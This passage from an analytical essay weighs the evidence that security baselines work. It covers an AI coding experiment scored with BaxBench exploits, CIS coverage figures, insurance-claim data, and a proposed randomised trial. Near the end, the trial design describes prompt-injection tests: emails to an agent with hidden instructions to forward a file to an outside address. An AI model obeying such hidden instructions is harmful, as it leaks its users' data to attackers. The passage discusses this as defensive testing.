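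The main measure also depends on a repair to the test software, which had a fault that stopped 22 of the programs written with requirements from starting. Before Farinha fixed it, 11 of the programs written with requirements passed every test, compared with 12 of those written without them. The security gain hardly depended on the repair, since 44 programs passed all their security tests before it and 46 did afterwards.

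The judge made mistakes in both directions. In two tasks it passed every security test for code that hadn't run. In another task, the agent had to write a program to calculate Fibonacci numbers. When given the requirements, it added an upper limit, so a request for the quadrillionth number failed at once. Without them, the program ran until the test software stopped it after a minute. The judge passed both versions, so the score didn't reflect a useful safeguard.

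The second set of tests, BaxBench, runs real exploits against complete web applications, so it doesn't need a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications under each of three prompts. One contained only the task, one added the requirements, and an "oracle" prompt named the weaknesses the exploits would target.

| Of 28 applications | Task only | With requirements | Oracle prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
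| Worked | 26 | 21 | 27 |
| Worked and resisted every exploit | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Share of working applications that resisted every exploit | 65% | 86% | 85% |

The share rose from 65% to 86% mainly because fewer applications worked. The number that were both working and secure rose by only one. In two further runs, in which a coding agent wrote the applications, that number fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

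A fairer comparison uses the 17 applications that the exploits could fully test under both of the first two prompts. Four were insecure only without the requirements, and none was insecure only with them. This suggests that the requirements help, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

Some of the failures came from checks that a security reviewer might well approve of. One application refused to start with the 11-character secret that BaxBench supplied, and another required a password of at least eight characters when the test used "pass1". But two of the six applications that worked only without the requirements failed because of coding errors, including a check that rejected every valid input.

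The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a model applies more safeguards when someone lists them. A text search found limits on the rate or size of requests in 16 of the 28 BaxBench applications written with requirements, and in none of those written without them. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the model produces more software that is both secure and working. No outside expert had reviewed Farinha's own requirements. The programs were ordinary software written by AI, so the results provide little evidence about whether a baseline protects an AI agent from prompt injection.

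### What CIS's coverage figures count

For version 2.0 of its Community Defense Model, CIS took the five most common types of attack from industry reports, such as ransomware and web application hacking. It listed the techniques that attackers use in each, as catalogued in MITRE's ATT&CK, and recorded which Safeguards defend against each technique. The coverage figure is a simple fraction:

coverage = techniques that at least one Safeguard defends against ÷ all techniques on the list

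By this count, the 56 Safeguards that CIS recommends starting with cover 77% of the techniques in the five attack types, and all 153 cover 91%. For ransomware alone, the figures are 78% and 92%. When CIS (2021) announced the results, it called the Controls "highly effective" against the top five attack types.

The fraction of techniques a baseline covers doesn't measure how many attacks fail. Jarose writes for CIS in *Cyber-Attack Defense* that a benchmark recommendation mapped to a technique "potentially mitigates, or disrupts" that step of an attack. A Safeguard that stops a technique one time in ten could therefore count as much as one that always stops it. The fraction also gives every technique equal weight. If a baseline covers nine out of ten techniques but criminals use the tenth in most attacks, its coverage is 90% and most attacks may still succeed.

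Coverage can also understate protection. Suppose an attack needs five successive steps, and each step has a Safeguard that stops it half the time, independently of the others. Only about 3% of attacks would get through. Converting the coverage figure into a rate of prevented attacks requires knowing how often attackers use each technique, how well each Safeguard works, and whether organisations have set it up properly.

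Other organisations then repeat the figure as evidence of effectiveness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Blueprint for Ransomware Defense* (2025) recommends 40 Safeguards and cites the finding that they defend against over 70% of ransomware techniques. An executive could easily take this to mean 70% fewer ransomware attacks.

According to Jarose, CIS's mappings for its Windows 10 benchmark link 74% of the benchmark's recommendations to a ransomware technique. This figure doesn't measure the share of ransomware techniques the benchmark covers, because a document could score 100% even if all its recommendations dealt with the same technique.

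The coverage figures are also too old to be very informative about AI. They use version 8.2 of ATT&CK, while version 20.0 has added AI prompt injection, according to Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site. CIS's *Evolving Cyber Defenses* (2026) says version 3.0 of the coverage model also considers when in an attack a Safeguard stops the attacker. That would help a firm choose between Safeguards, but it still wouldn't measure prevention.

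### Insurance claims and careful firms

The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials come closest here to measuring harm. Organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate, according to National Cyber Security Centre data cited by DSIT. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim and that "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

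The insurance data can't prove that certifying to a baseline reduces security failures, because organisations mostly choose whether to certify. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year for every 100 policies and careless firms make five. If every careful firm certifies and no careless one does, the certified firms will make 80% fewer claims per policy even if certification has no effect.

DSIT's survey of 606 current and former users of the scheme shows signs of this problem. Respondents thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without certifying. DSIT comments that such organisations may be more inclined towards security anyway, though they may also be overconfident. Among respondents, 76% had also taken preventive steps beyond the scheme's controls. Those steps could account for some of the difference in claims, although interviews suggested that the scheme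 had prompted some of them.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the difference is large and firms don't divide so neatly into careful and careless. Comparing organisations with the same policy also removes one obvious source of bias. But the true effect could be much smaller than 80%, and the figures don't show how much smaller.

DSIT also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. This is useful evidence that the controls work technically, but the study counted vulnerabilities rather than break-ins.

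None of these studies compares incidents before and after organisations adopted a baseline written for AI. Such a comparison would be unlikely to show much yet for the newest baselines, because even the earliest adopters of CIS's April 2026 guides would have less than eight months of incidents to count.

### Whether compliance displaces security work

Compliance takes staff time away from other work. At 15 minutes each, the 320 questions in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire would take one person 80 hours, or two working weeks. If that person is the firm's only security engineer, an AI agent that processes invoices with a copy of an administrator's key may keep that key for another two weeks. The problem is worse for AI because the items easiest to show an auditor, such as a policy with a recent review date, do little to limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

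The reply is that many firms wouldn't have spent those two weeks on better security. DSIT reports that 72% of organisations that had never held a Cyber Essentials certificate used no other security scheme or standard. For those organisations, implementing a short list of controls may be their first organised security work. The scheme's users don't seem complacent either, as they rated their concern about becoming the victim of an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never certified. Certificates can also save users work, and 48% said they spent less time checking suppliers that had one.

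These are all self-reports by organisations, and worried firms may be more likely to certify. Still, the objection seems much stronger for a firm that already has good security than for one that has almost none. It is also stronger against a long questionnaire than against a setting that a script can check in a second. Writers of baselines could partly weaken the objection by asking for fewer documents and more settings.

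### A study that could answer the question

Insurers may already hold data that could improve on the existing evidence. Some firms get certified only because a customer starts to require it, so their certification depends less on how careful they already were. An insurer could compare the change in those firms' claims after certification with the change over the same period at similar firms that had no such customer. Customers might still impose the requirement on riskier suppliers, but this would be a fairer test than comparing all certified firms with all uncertified ones.

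For AI, a randomised trial would be better and seems feasible. An insurer or a state government could recruit organisations that already run an agent with access to email and files. Half of them, chosen at random, would immediately get help applying a short baseline: an inventory of the agent's credentials, the fewest permissions it needs, and human approval for payments and attachments. The other half would get the same help a year later. Both groups would have the same logging from the start, because an organisation that improves its logs will find more incidents even if it suffers fewer.

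The researchers would check compliance by inspecting the systems rather than relying on a questionnaire. They would compare the groups as originally assigned, including organisations that never finished the work, because counting only those that finished would again mean comparing careful organisations with everyone else.

Testing a baseline in a trial is difficult mainly because serious incidents are rare. If 10% of organisations would normally have one in a year and the baseline halves that, the trial needs about 870 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the normal rate is 2%, it needs about 4,600.

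Simulated attacks would make a much smaller trial possible. With each organisation's consent, researchers could send its agent emails containing hidden instructions to forward a dummy file to an address the researchers control. If this worked against 40% of the agents without the baseline and 20% with it, about 165 organisations would be enough. The attacks would have to vary, and the people applying the baseline shouldn't know what the attacks contain. Otherwise the trial would have the same problem as the Ansible study, which tested against a list that the participants had already seen.

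Simulated attacks would show whether the baseline stops a known kind of attack. Over time, insurance claims and blind reviews of the logs would show whether real losses also fall. The researchers should also record how many hours each organisation spends on paperwork and how many on changing its systems. If the group using the baseline does more paperwork but takes longer to fix known flaws than the other group, the baseline is displacing security work.
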